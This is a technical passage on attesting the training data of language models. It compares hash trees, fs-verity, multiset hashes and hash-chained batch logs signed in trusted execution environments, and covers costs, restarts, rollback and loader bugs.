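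With 4,096-byte blocks, each block of the tree holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, and the tree is about 1/127 the size of a large file. For 60 TB, that is roughly 470 GB, four times the size of the tree over samples. The levels above the lowest one need less than 4 GB, so they can stay in memory. When a program reads a file in sequence, the kernel has usually checked the necessary hashes already, because one hash block covers 128 data blocks. Random reads are slower, according to the documentation. A loader that shuffles the entire corpus would need to read a 4 KB hash block for most samples, in addition to the 33 KB sample itself.

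For large clusters, the bigger obstacle may be that only local file systems support fs-verity so far, while a cluster with thousands of GPUs is likely to read its corpus over a network. For protected files, the kernel also turns off direct I/O, a way of reading that bypasses the system's cache.

Both mechanisms use a root whose leaves are blocks, so neither uses the developer's published root, whose leaves are samples. The developer could publish the block-level root instead, but it is less convenient for inspections. An inclusion proof would contain up to five blocks of hashes, or about 20 KB, compared with 992 bytes for the sample-level root. All blocks of a file also share one salt, so opening one sample would let outsiders test guesses about its neighbors. A better solution is for a program in a TEE to read the corpus once, compute both roots from the same copy of each sample and attest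 that the roots commit to the same data.

### Multiplying hashes as samples arrive

The fourth remedy needs no tree on the disk. The loader combines the hashes of all the samples it reads into one running value and compares this value with an expected one at the end. An ordinary hash over the samples in reading order would be unsuitable, because every shuffle would give a different result. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced hashes that avoid this problem. A multiset is a collection whose members have no order but can occur more than once. PAL\*M uses the version based on multiplication:

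MSH(*M*) = ∏ *h*(*b*)^*M*_b (mod *q*), multiplied over all distinct records *b* in *M*

Here *M* is the collection, *M*_b is the number of times record *b* occurs in it, *q* is a large prime, and *h* turns a record into a number below *q*. When the loader reads record *b*, it multiplies the running value by *h*(*b*) and keeps the remainder after division by *q*. A record that it reads twice enters the product twice.

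If *q* = 101 and three records have the hash values 7, 12 and 30, their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by *q*. Reading the records in the order 30, 12, 7 gives the same result, as the running value goes from 30 to 57 to 96. If the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash value is 31, the product is 2,604 and the remainder is 79.

Cheating is easy with such a small prime. For example, two records with the values 8 and 12 also give 96. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, and *h* prevents an attacker from choosing a record's value freely. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding two collections with the same product is then infeasible if *h* behaves like a random function and discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Computing a discrete logarithm means finding the exponent *x* given only *g* and the remainder of *g*ˣ.

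Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record together with its index, the position that the loader asked for, and multiply the resulting hashes. If they hashed the records alone, the operator could answer a request for record 5 with record 9, and a later request for record 9 with record 5, without changing the product. By repeating such swaps throughout the run, the operator could put the corpus in any order, for instance with all the articles from one newspaper at the end. With the index included, record 9 has a different hash when it is returned in place of record 5, so the final product is wrong.

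The index ties each record to its request, but the product does not depend on the order of the requests. If the loader reads record 5 for the first batch in one run and for the last batch in another, both runs end with the same product. A matching product therefore shows that the loader read the committed records, each as often as expected, but not which records were in the same batch.

### Finding out at the end

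A mismatch in the product appears only after the changed record has influenced the model. Clarke, Suh and colleagues argue in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data* that a program can safely delay checking its data, provided it checks before any critical operation, meaning one that sends a result out of the protected environment. A hash tree checks every access, with overhead that grows with the logarithm of the data's size, whereas a multiset hash adds constant overhead per access and postpones the check.

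In training, the critical operation would be signing a quote for the finished model. If the operator has changed a sample, the quote contains the wrong product and the verifier rejects it, so a late check is enough for a claim made to outsiders. But a late check has a drawback for the developer, because one damaged record among 1.83 billion can leave a months-long run without its evidence, and the developer cannot tell from the product which record was damaged.

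Late checking also means that the loader processes records before they are verified. An attacker could use a malformed record to take over the program and make it report the expected product. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, to confirm that their attestation protocol met their security goals. However, their model assumes that the software in the virtual machine is trustworthy, so the result does not cover bugs in the loader.

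### What PAL\*M cost on BookCorpus

The prototype ran in a TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a training run, its quote covers hashes of the dataset, model architecture, training settings, tokenizer and finished weights, as well as the GPU's own attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus split into sequences of 1,024 tokens. They compared this run with training on the same protected machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

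| | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training time without measurement | 401.60 min | 401.20 min |
| Training time with PAL\*M | 401.65 min | 425.03 min |
| Time spent hashing | 2.27 s | 23.86 min |
| Memory used by the dataset | 2.74 GB | 0.04 GB |
| Reported overhead | 0.014% | 5.61% |

The 5.61 percent figure is the extra time as a share of the total time with measurement. Training took 5.9 percent longer with measurement than without it.

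With the dataset in memory, PAL\*M hashed 2.74 GB in 2.27 seconds, or about 1.2 GB per second, which fits the assumption of one gigabyte per second per core. With the dataset on disk, hashing took about 630 times as long. Nearly all of that time was spent on arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers, which took 2.44 milliseconds per record. This time hardly depends on what the records are used for, so the relative overhead is smaller when the model takes longer to process each one. GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record. When Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, computation took 197 to 376 milliseconds per record, and the reported overhead fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. But the time to compute simple statistics over BookCorpus rose from 332 to 577 minutes.

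Processing 1.83 billion records at 2.44 milliseconds each would take about 1,240 core-hours. Hashing the same 60 TB without the multiplication would take about 17 core-hours. The next table compares the four remedies for one pass through that corpus in random order. The multiset figure uses a measured time per record. The others are calculated at one gigabyte per second and exclude disk read time.

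| Remedy | Computation | Stored in addition to the corpus | What happens to a changed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash, corpus in memory | 17 core-hours | Nothing | The loader can reject it before training |
| Inclusion proofs | 19 core-hours | 118 GB, plus any salts | The loader rejects it before use |
| fs-verity or dm-verity | 19 core-hours | 470 GB | The read fails |
| Multiset hash | 1,240 core-hours | Nothing | The final product is wrong |

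The multiset hash takes far more computation than any of the other three. Its work per record stays constant while that of an inclusion proof grows with the corpus, but the proof's 31 steps of SHA-256 still take much less computation than PAL\*M's arithmetic. For a large training run, 1,240 core-hours is still a small amount, and many loaders can share the work because multiplying their separate products gives the product for the whole corpus.

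The prototype, which is written in Python, could also be made faster. Chantasantitam and colleagues attribute its overhead to an exponentiation and a multiplication for each record, although according to the formula, a record that occurs once needs only the multiplication. In a test on dataset statistics, they replaced the large prime with an elliptic curve and cut the measurement overhead by 47 percent. This variant's running time depends on the data and could leak information about it, so they recommend the variant only for public datasets.

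Clarke and colleagues also describe a version that takes less computation. It adds hashes instead of multiplying them, but it needs a secret key. Attested programs could protect the key, but then outsiders could not recompute the result, and anyone who extracted the key might be able to forge it.

The verifier also needs to know which product to expect, and it cannot calculate this from the published root. PAL\*M has a separate operation that reads the dataset once and attests that an ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same data. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that the operation can also link the multiset hash to the root of a hash tree. On one percent of BookCorpus, it took 3.65 milliseconds per record. At that rate, 1.83 billion records would need another 1,860 core-hours, but only once per corpus.

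### A run that stops partway through the corpus

PAL\*M's comparison works only if the loader reads every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues regard this as common in work with language models, but a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps may well stop partway through an epoch (one full pass through the corpus). In the example with three records, a run that ends after the values 7 and 12 has the product 84. The verifier expected 96 and cannot tell from the number whether the loader skipped a record or the operator changed one. Having the loader read the remaining records just to complete the product would be worse, because the quote would then cover data the model was never trained on.

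If only a few records are missing, the verifier can divide the expected product by their hash values. Modulo 101, dividing 96 by 30 gives 84, because 84 × 30 leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. To do this, the verifier must know which records are missing and have trusted hash values for them. After a run that covered half the corpus, calculating those values would take half as long as another full pass. The developer could instead calculate each file's expected product in advance and have the loader finish one file before starting the next. Only the last file would then be incomplete, but the loader could no longer shuffle samples across files.

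Because PyTorch's workers read ahead, the product may include samples that the model had not yet used when the run stopped. The loader can prevent this by adding a sample to the product only when it returns its batch.

After a crash, a run resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. If the last checkpoint is 1,000 steps old, the loader reads the samples from those steps again, and they enter the product twice unless the run also restores the product to its value at the checkpoint. The checkpoint must therefore include the product. It also needs a tag, computed with a key from inside the TEE, that covers the weights and the product together. Otherwise the operator could combine the weights from one checkpoint with the product from another.

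Inclusion proofs and block-level trees avoid these difficulties because each check is complete on its own. But a successful check leaves no record. If a run stops halfway through the corpus, every sample it read will have passed, but the verifier will still not know which half the model was trained on.

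## Recording which samples entered each batch

The loader can preserve that information by adding an entry to a batch log at every training step. The operator controls the disks that store the log, so each entry also contains a hash that depends on all earlier entries. Anyone who edits an entry then has to change every later hash, including the last one, which the hardware signs.

### What an entry contains

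A batch log for the committed corpus could use these fields:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 8 bytes | Exposes missing and repeated steps |
| Previous chain value | 32 bytes | Ties the entry to all earlier ones |
| Corpus root | 32 bytes | Identifies the corpus that the indices refer to |
| Sample indices, in batch order | 8 bytes each | Give each sample's position in the hash tree |
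| Seeds | 32 bytes | Let a verifier repeat the loader's random choices |
| Version of the transformations | 32 bytes | Hash of the code and settings that turn samples into model input |
| Hash of the finished batch | 32 bytes | Ties the entry to the numbers the training code received |

A hash of the finished batch lets a verifier check the loader's record, even though the indices, seeds and transformation code in principle already determine the batch. The verifier picks a step, obtains its samples, applies the recorded transformations and compares the hashes. A mismatch means that the loader did something other than what it recorded, perhaps because of a bug in a library. The hash has to cover the array's shape as well as its bytes, since the same bytes can represent one sequence of 8,192 tokens or two of 4,096.

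Some designs store no indices. In the public mode of Akgül and colleagues, the verifier recomputes each batch from a seed and the step number. Su and colleagues also fix every batch in advance, using the committed dataset, the training rules and metadata for repeating the run. This leaves almost nothing to log, but the recomputed batch is the one the loader should have used, which may differ from the one it did use if the loader skipped a batch or changed its seed. Explicit indices remain correct in those cases.

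Liu and Sharma record content instead of positions. Each log entry has a secure hash of the whole batch and a faster, weaker hash of every window of *L* consecutive tokens. A verifier can search the window hashes for a passage of text, or confirm that it is absent, even if the developer never committed to a corpus. The drawback is that with four-byte window hashes, the log for 15 trillion tokens would be about as large as the corpus itself, 60 TB.

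### Three steps of the chain

The four-article corpus from the earlier example has root *R* and is loaded in batches of two articles. The log begins with a start record that contains *R*, the sample count, a hash of the model's initial weights and a random number chosen by the verifier. The random number shows that the run began after the verifier chose that number. The hash of the start record is *c*₀.

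At each step *t*, the loader encodes all the fields except the previous chain value as *r*ₜ and computes

*c*ₜ = *H*(*c*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₜ).

Suppose the first two batches go through the corpus once and the third begins a second epoch. With seeds *s*ₜ, transformation version *v* and batch hash *b*ₜ, the first three steps are:

1. The batch contains articles 2 and 0, so *r*₁ = enc(1, *R*, [2, 0], *s*₁, *v*, *b*₁) and *c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀ ‖ *r*₁).
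2. The batch contains articles 3 and 1, so *r*₂ = enc(2, *R*, [3, 1], *s*₂, *v*, *b*₂) and *c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *r*₂).
3. The batch contains articles 1 and 2, so *r*₃ = enc(3, *R*, [1, 2], *s*₃, *v*, *b*₃) and *c*₃ = *H*(*c*₂ ‖ *r*₃).

A verifier who has the start record, the three entries and a trusted copy of *c*₃ can repeat the calculation. If the developer tries to hide the use of article 3 by writing 0 in its place, *r*₂ changes, and so do *c*₂ and *c*₃. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third also changes the final value.

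The trusted copy is essential because computing the chain requires no secret. A developer could invent three batches and produce a consistent log of training that never happened. Xu and colleagues, whose training ledger is also a hash chain, acknowledge that it establishes the integrity of the records but not the correctness of the training.

### Fifteen gigabytes of indices

With 2,048 samples per batch, one pass through the corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes

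1.83 billion / 2,048 ≈ 894,000 steps.

Each entry has 16,384 bytes of indices and 168 bytes of other fields. Over the whole run, the indices take up about 15 GB and the other fields 150 MB. Four-byte indices would be long enough for this corpus and would halve the total. Even at 15 GB, the log is a quarter the size of the list of leaf hashes, and one processor core hashing one gigabyte per second could recompute the entire chain in about 15 seconds. Hashing the finished batches is more work, at 67 MB per step, but one core can still hash each batch in less than a tenth of a second.

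The chain is less convenient for checking a single entry. To connect entry 500,000 to the final chain value, a verifier needs all 394,000 entries that follow it, or about 6.5 GB. If the loader also builds a hash tree over the entries, the verifier needs only 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes.

### From the chain to a quote

The simplest way to get the chain value signed is to put it in REPORTDATA, the 64-byte field for software-supplied data. The verifier also needs the step number and a hash of the current weights, so the loader can hash all three together and use the remaining 32 bytes for a fresh random number. Duddu and colleagues use the equivalent SGX field the same way. Linux kernel documentation describes a single interface to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP that accepts up to 64 bytes. The documentation recommends including a random number to guard against replay, but the kernel does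 not enforce this.

Alternatively, the loader can extend a runtime register, RTMR[3], with a 48-byte hash of *r*ₜ at every step. The register's extension rule has the same form as the chain rule, so the register holds the chain. This gives better protection against a bug in the virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the software could put any chain value in REPORTDATA, but could only add false entries to the register, not remove earlier ones. However, the register resets to zero when the virtual machine restarts, and not all platforms have one. Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, lists such registers for Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE, but not for AMD's SEV-SNP.

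If a run finishes without trouble, one quote at the end is enough, because the final chain value covers every entry. But if the machine crashes before then, the chain value in protected memory is lost and the hardware can no longer sign it, so it makes sense to request a quote with every checkpoint.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds for an attestation that covers both the TDX virtual machine and the H100 GPU. Pausing training for 0.9 seconds at each of the 894,000 steps would add more than nine days. Attesting once every 1,000 steps would add about 13 minutes.

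Regular quotes also help a verifier track firmware updates. According to the Linux kernel documentation page *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the host can replace Intel's TDX module while virtual machines keep running. One version field in the quote then changes, while another keeps the version from launch. A verifier who sees only the final quote would not know which versions ran in between, and one of them might turn out to have a flaw.

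The loader could also sign every entry with its own key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes using hardware attestation to certify a key once and then signing later statements with that key, which takes much less work than a new attestation. However, anyone who steals the key can sign false entries. Liu and Sharma limit the damage by using each key for one record and hashing that key to derive the next. A thief could then forge later records but not earlier ones, if the program has deleted the old keys.

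### Batches that the loader reads but the model never uses

Each PyTorch worker reads two batches ahead, so a training process with eight workers may have up to 16 batches waiting when the run stops. With 2,048 samples per batch, a loader that logged samples as it read them could list up to 32,768 samples that never reached the model.

The program should write the entry when the training code takes a batch for an update. The attested program therefore has to include the training loop, because a loader on a separate machine can record only that it sent the batch. Liu and Sharma's software treats each update as a transaction. It records the hash of the batch before the update starts and adds the result and a signature when the update is complete. If a crash occurs in between, a verifier can see that the record is unfinished.

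Even a completed step may leave the weights unchanged. In low-precision training, gradients sometimes exceed the largest number the format can represent, and the program discards them. An extra field in the log entry could mark such a batch as read but not applied. The log cannot be used to verify that the other batches changed the weights as claimed.

### Many loaders feeding one update

A large run has many loaders. Suppose 256 virtual machines with eight GPUs each process one sample per GPU, which gives the batch of 2,048. Each machine keeps its own chain for the eight samples it handles. Once per step, a coordinating program collects the 256 chain values in a fixed order, builds a small hash tree over them with root *M*ₜ, and extends a joint chain:

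*J*ₜ = *H*(*J*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *t* ‖ *M*ₜ).

The machines already exchange gradients at every step, so another 8 KB of hashes adds little traffic. To check one sample, a verifier needs the joint log, the entry from the machine that loaded the sample, and eight sibling hashes.

The coordinator must verify that the chain values come from genuine loaders. The machines can check each other's quotes at the start and set up encrypted connections. One quote from the coordinator then covers the joint log. A verifier who does not want to rely on the keys for those connections could instead request a quote from every machine at every checkpoint. That would produce about 229,000 quotes over the run, though the machines would generate them in parallel.

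If one machine's chain value does not arrive, the coordinator has to wait or stop the run. Otherwise, the operator could block that machine's log traffic while its gradients still reached the other machines, and eight samples per step would affect the model without appearing in the joint log.

When a very large model is split across several GPUs, those GPUs may all process the same samples. Only one loader in each such group should log them, or the verifier will see repetitions in the log that did not occur in training.

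### A restart forks the chain

Suppose the program saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and the machine crashes at step 10,700. The new run loads the checkpoint and repeats step 10,001. If the loader restores its seeds and position exactly, it produces the same entries and chain values as before. If anything differs, the log has two valid branches starting at *c*₁₀,₀₀₀.

The loader should therefore add a restart record that names the checkpoint and the last known value of the abandoned branch. The developer should also keep the abandoned entries, because without them a verifier who holds a quote from step 10,500 cannot match it to the final log and may suspect fraud.

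As with the multiset product, the operator must not be able to pair the weights from one step with the chain value from an earlier one, or the samples from the steps in between would be missing from the model's history. The quote made at each checkpoint prevents this if it covers both the chain value and a hash of the saved state, including the optimizer state. Before resuming, the new virtual machine checks the quote and compares both values with what it has loaded. This check doesn't depend on a secret key surviving the crash.

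### Rollback and skipped batches

An attestation quote from step 10,000 stays valid after the run has passed that step. A restarted virtual machine keeps no record of later steps, so the operator can give it an old disk with an old but genuine quote. The operator can therefore roll the run back to any checkpoint, train several branches and keep the preferred one.

As long as the weights and the chain value stay together, the surviving branch's log still lists every sample in that branch, so rollback cannot conceal a pirated novel that influenced the final model. Rollback can still conceal the other branches. Publishers mostly would not care about those, but a treaty partner would if it wanted to know how many models a developer trained or how much computing power the developer used.

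Liu and Sharma have another reason to prevent retries. Their system repeats a random selection of updates to catch cheating, so a dishonest trainer could start again until the selection missed the false ones. Their verifier allows one attempt for each random number it issues and rejects a run that stops early. That rule may work for small experiments, but a run that lasts several months on thousands of GPUs will almost certainly crash at some point.

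A less drastic remedy is a counter that the operator cannot decrease. The loader increments it at each checkpoint, includes the new value in the quote, and compares the quoted value with the counter at a restart. The counter has to be outside the virtual machine, and preferably outside the host, since a run may move to another machine after a hardware failure.

Publishing the chain values achieves the same result and leaves evidence for others. *Attestable Audits* (2025) similarly sends the results of model evaluations and their attestations to a transparency log, and Liu and Sharma's client streams each record to an outside verifier during training. Publishing one value every 1,000 steps takes only 29 KB for the large corpus. At a restart, the loader sends the log a fresh random number, and the log returns its latest entry with a signature over both, so the operator can block the reply but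 cannot substitute an older one. If the log accepts only entries that continue the latest one or declare a restart, two copies of the run cannot both register as the original. The operator could still repeat up to 1,000 steps between publications without leaving a trace.

Skipped batches need their own record. A developer may have a good reason to skip some, such as a sudden rise in the model's loss. The operator could also cause a skip by dropping traffic between a loader and the training program. If the program then takes the next batch, the operator can choose which samples the model misses. Numbering batches separately from training steps exposes the gap, and the program can stop unless the developer's settings allow a skip. The gap doesn't make the other entries false, but it contradicts a claim that the model was trained on the whole corpus.

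### VerifiableFL and its graph of data transformations

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for federated learning that signs records throughout training instead of only at the start. In federated learning, several data providers train copies of a model on their own data. After each round, a model provider combines their updates and sends out a new version. Any participant might cheat, for instance by skipping a step that removes personal information.

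The system runs each task in what Guo and colleagues call an exclave, an environment that protects the integrity of code and data but not their secrecy. They chose this design because attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, such as timing differences, and an attacker who extracts a signing key can forge records. An exclave's only secret is a signing key held in a separate security processor, where software cannot read it. Their criticism also applies to the quotes described above, because TDX relies on Intel's Quoting Enclave, a program that holds its key in protected memory.

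After a task, the exclave produces a signed record with a measurement of its code and hashes of all inputs and outputs. For a training task, the record includes hashes of the global model the task received, its dataset and the updated model. The dataset's hash is the root of a dm-verity tree with a random salt.

An auditor assembles the records into a graph in three steps:

1. Check each signature and discard any record that fails.
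2. Index the remaining records by the hashes of their inputs.
3. Draw a connection wherever one record's output hash equals another's input hash.

If someone changes a model update between two tasks, the hashes no longer match, and the graph is missing a connection. The auditor also compares each code measurement with a list of approved programs and each dataset root with those from other rounds. Some violations leave a graph that looks complete. For instance, if a model provider ignores one participant's updates, the auditor can detect this only by comparing the graph's shape with the expected one. The service that stores the records needs no special trust, because altered records fail the signature check and missing ones leave gaps in the graph.

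Exclaves would require changes to AMD's firmware, which Guo and colleagues could not make. Their prototype uses AMD's existing confidential virtual machines with a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, in a more privileged part of the same virtual machine. By their own account, the guarantees are slightly weaker. They trained six small models with four data providers for ten rounds and compared the speed with that of unprotected training:

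| Model | Slowdown from confidential virtual machines alone | Slowdown with VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | under 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | 7% | 11% |

Signing accounts for little of the slowdown. Creating and signing a report took 4 milliseconds with the virtual TPM, and fetching one from AMD's security processor took less than 7. Hashing one gigabyte took 687 milliseconds. Much of the slowdown comes from running tasks in separate virtual machines and sending the model between them. For GPT-2, the framework that handles this communication took 17 percent of the total time.

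The protected disk also had 62 percent lower sequential read throughput than an ordinary one, but text needs little bandwidth. Reading the 60 TB corpus once over 90 days requires about 8 MB per second across the whole cluster, while the disk in the test could deliver up to 200 MB per second without protection. Images or video would leave much less spare bandwidth.

The auditor took 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph for 100 data providers and 1,000 rounds, and the records took up 162 MB. The records were synthetic, so the test measured the auditor's work, not a real run of that size.

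Each VerifiableFL record covers one task in one round and identifies the whole dataset, so an auditor can tell which corpus a participant used but not which samples were in a batch. Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that the code ran at least once with those inputs and outputs, so a participant could run a task several times and submit the result it liked best, much as an operator can with rollback.

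The design could in principle treat every training step as a task. If each step on each machine took the same time and storage as the audit measured per provider and round, 894,000 steps on 256 machines would take about 12 hours to check and 370 GB to store. A hash chain with a quote every 1,000 steps records the same batches with far fewer signatures, so it is the better choice when one developer controls all the machines. Signing every transformation is more useful when participants do not trust each other and the auditor needs to know who deviated.

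### The state of deployment

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published an attested batch log for a large training run. Liu and Sharma come closest. They tested their system on language models with up to 2.02 billion weights and opened a public leaderboard to which developers can stream their records. With the system running on two GPUs, each training step of the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures include the fingerprints of the weights and the repeated updates, so logging the batches alone should take less time and memory.

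However, their implementation relies on an obfuscated program, rather than a TEE, to measure the rest of the software and hold the signing keys. It assumes that the trainer cannot extract or imitate that program. Because the trainer fully controls the machine's ordinary software, this is a weaker basis for trust than keys in hardware. It may be adequate for a research leaderboard, but a treaty partner would have reason to want stronger assurance.

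Other proposals record training in larger units. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) uses signed claims about a whole run, with digests of the datasets, the sampling policy, the seeds and a checksum of the log. Spoczynski and colleagues link one stage of the pipeline to the next. *SciCheck* (2026) commits to a checkpoint after every epoch, so a model that goes through its corpus once would have a single commitment for all 894,000 steps.

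Industry has started to standardize this kind of evidence for AI systems in use. The Linux Foundation, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, has taken on TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested records of what AI agents do. The foundation's announcement describes TRACE as a standard for agents in operation, not for training.

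## What the commitment and the log add to a hash of the loader program

A developer who finds the corpus root and the batch log too burdensome might offer a verifier less. The minimum is a *program hash*, a quote showing that a loader the verifier has examined was running. The developer could also have the loader extend RTMR[3] with a hash of its *configuration*, which names the data directory and sets the batch size, the seed and the mixture (the share of training data from each source). With an *enforced root*, the measured configuration also contains the corpus root, and the loader stops at any sample that does not verify against it. The fullest option adds the *batch log* to these three.

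In the following table, each column includes the evidence in the columns to its left.

| Event | Program hash | Configuration and seed | Enforced root | Batch log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator mounts other files under the same names | Hidden | Hidden | Run stops | Run stops |
| The operator alters one record on disk | Hidden | Hidden | Run stops | Run stops |
| A sample enters two batches | Hidden | Visible only if planned | Visible only if planned | Visible |
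| The mixture changes in mid-run | Hidden | Partly visible | Partly visible | Visible |
| The loader skips batches after a restart | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| The training code gets data by a second path outside the loader | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Measuring the configuration does little against a dishonest operator, because a configuration names files without fixing their contents. The enforced root fixes the contents and prevents the operator from returning article 9 when the loader requests article 5. The loader may still request article 9 twice. A verifier expects this repetition if the configuration calls for two passes through the corpus, but only the log shows repetition caused by a bug.

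Changes to the mixture are common and often legitimate. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model with 30 billion weights, describes new mixtures at steps 210,000 and 240,000 of a run of about 350,000 steps. If the developer restarts the virtual machine to make such a change, the registers reset to zero. A quote from the last launch then covers only the last mixture, so the verifier would need a quote from every launch.

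The mixture can also shift while the configuration stays the same. Near the end of training for the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), some of the smaller datasets ran out, so the remaining ones made up a larger share of each batch than the developers intended. A verifier could have predicted this from the loader's code and the dataset sizes, but with a log it would only need to count the samples from each dataset.

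None of the measures in the table's columns helps if the training code gets data without using the loader, because neither the root nor the log covers data that the loader never handles.

### The objection that the log is redundant

A deterministic program with fixed inputs always gives the same output. If the verifier knows the loader, the root, the sample count and the seed, it can work out which samples belong in batch 500,000 without any record. The log therefore seems redundant, and it takes up about 15 GB, compared with 32 bytes for the seed.

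Several designs rely on this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers calculate the seed from the dataset, so that a verifier who has only the hashes of the samples can recompute the order. Su and colleagues likewise fix every batch before training starts. A fixed seed also limits the developer's freedom to choose a convenient order, whereas a log only records the order the developer chose.

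The objection is largely right for a run that starts once, follows its configuration and ends on schedule. For such a run, the log would add only a check on the loader's correctness. The log's value beyond that depends on how often real runs depart from their plans, and recent reports suggest that they often do.

### Restarts and the order of samples

One of the faults that the developers of the 30-billion-weight model found was in the data loader. When they resumed training with the same batch size but divided the batch among a different number of data-parallel groups (GPUs that each process part of a batch), the sampler did not keep the previous order. *No Second Run* does not describe the mechanism, but a small example shows how this can happen.

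In a small example, a loader splits eight shuffled samples, numbered 0 to 7, between two machines, with a batch size of four. One machine gets samples 0 to 3, the other gets 4 to 7, and each contributes two samples per step. The first batch is 0, 1, 4, 5 and the second should be 2, 3, 6, 7. But the run stops after the first batch and resumes on four machines. The loader now gives them the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and each contributes one sample per step. The run resumes at the second step, so the second batch is 1, 3, 5, 7. Samples 1 and 5 have been used twice, and 2 and 6 have not been used at all. The corpus, seed and batch size never changed and every sample passed its inclusion proof, but a verifier who recomputed the order for two machines would be wrong about the second batch.

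Other runs have had different trouble after an interruption:

- In *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, the loader lost its place in the corpus. It began a fresh pass for the last 4.8 billion of 59.9 billion tokens and read them from a snapshot that was 0.42 billion tokens smaller than the original. An enforced root would have stopped the run at the first missing sample, unless the developer had committed to the smaller snapshot as well.
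- In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes a model with 120 billion weights, the checkpoint from step 3,009 was corrupt. The next phase of training started from step 2,909, so the logs contain two versions of the hundred steps in between. Only the later version belongs to the history of the released model, and a seed cannot tell a verifier which one to count.

A sensible compromise is for the developer to record only the seed and any exceptions, such as a restart, a change in the number of machines or a new data mixture. The record of exceptions would take up a few kilobytes, and the verifier could recompute everything else. However, it would omit any exceptions that nobody noticed.

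Developers may not notice every exception. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five newly released language models on three training frameworks at Amazon and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error and the loss fell as usual. Five of the silent problems appeared when a run resumed from a checkpoint and part of its state, such as the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer's step count or the position in the data, differed from what the program had saved. A developer with one of these faults would have listed "resumed from checkpoint" as an exception and believed the entry was complete.

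### Interventions, model-dependent selection and bugs

People also intervene during training. *TokenSmith* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting training data, describes how the team behind the OLMo language models investigated sudden rises in the loss and found sequences with repeated strings of tokens in the batches responsible. A developer who finds this may decide to skip similar batches for the rest of the run. A seed chosen at the start cannot determine that decision, because it depends on a person's judgment during training.

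Some loaders use the model being trained to help choose samples. For example, a loader might compute the model's loss on 4,096 candidates and train on the 2,048 with the highest loss. To recompute one of these batches, the verifier needs the weights from that step and has to run the model on all the candidates. Recomputing every batch would require repeating the training. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning and other methods in which the data is not known in advance. A log would still list the samples the loader picked, but it would not show that the loader followed the stated rule.

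Loader bugs are a weaker argument for the log than they first appear, because a verifier who runs the same faulty program with the same inputs gets the same faulty batches. If the bug is deterministic, the recomputed batches still match, but the match also hides the bug. To find it, the verifier has to write its own version from the loader's documentation and compare the output with a record of what the real loader did. Wen and colleagues apply this principle in their checks, none of which uses a reference produced by the code under test. Some bugs also depend on timing, for instance when two worker processes finish in an unexpected order, and these may not recur when the verifier runs the program again.

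A list of sample indices would miss many bugs. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, every batch contained the right samples, but the framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model did not learn to stop. A verifier could detect this kind of error from the hash of the finished batch if the hash covers the mask that marks which tokens count toward the loss.

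### Audits without the loader

Recomputing the batches requires a working loader with the right library versions, the number of machines at each stage and any settings that affect the order of the samples. The training software for the 30-billion-weight model and its two pilot runs went through more than 130 versions and had 106 configurable settings, according to *No Second Run*. A regulator investigating a complaint several years later might struggle to rebuild the right version for each part of the run, but would need only a description of the log's format to read it.

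A log also lets verifiers divide the work. A specialist laboratory could examine the loader's source code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the hashes of the versions it accepts. A publisher or a customer could then check log entries against those hashes without seeing the code. If the only evidence were a seed, each would need a copy of the loader or have to trust someone else's recomputation.

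The reasonable choice for a large run is to both fix the seed and keep the log. The verifier can then recompute the planned batches, compare them with the logged ones and ask the developer to explain any differences. In a well-run project, the differences should occur mostly around a few restarts and documented changes.

### Why the program hash stays necessary

Suppose a developer alters the loader so that it trains the model on pirated novels but logs the indices of licensed articles and computes each batch hash from those articles. The log's chain is intact, the root is correct, and genuine hardware signs the final chain value. A verifier who picks a step, obtains the articles and recomputes the batch hash will also find a match. The only trace of the fraud in the quote is the measurement of the altered program.

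The log, like REPORTDATA, is therefore only as reliable as the program that writes it. Chantasantitam and colleagues reason the same way about an operator who loads an image with a backdoor that misreports the dataset. The quote would expose this substitution. If the developer changes the software during the run, the verifier has to examine each new version, and the log's restart record should contain that version's hash.

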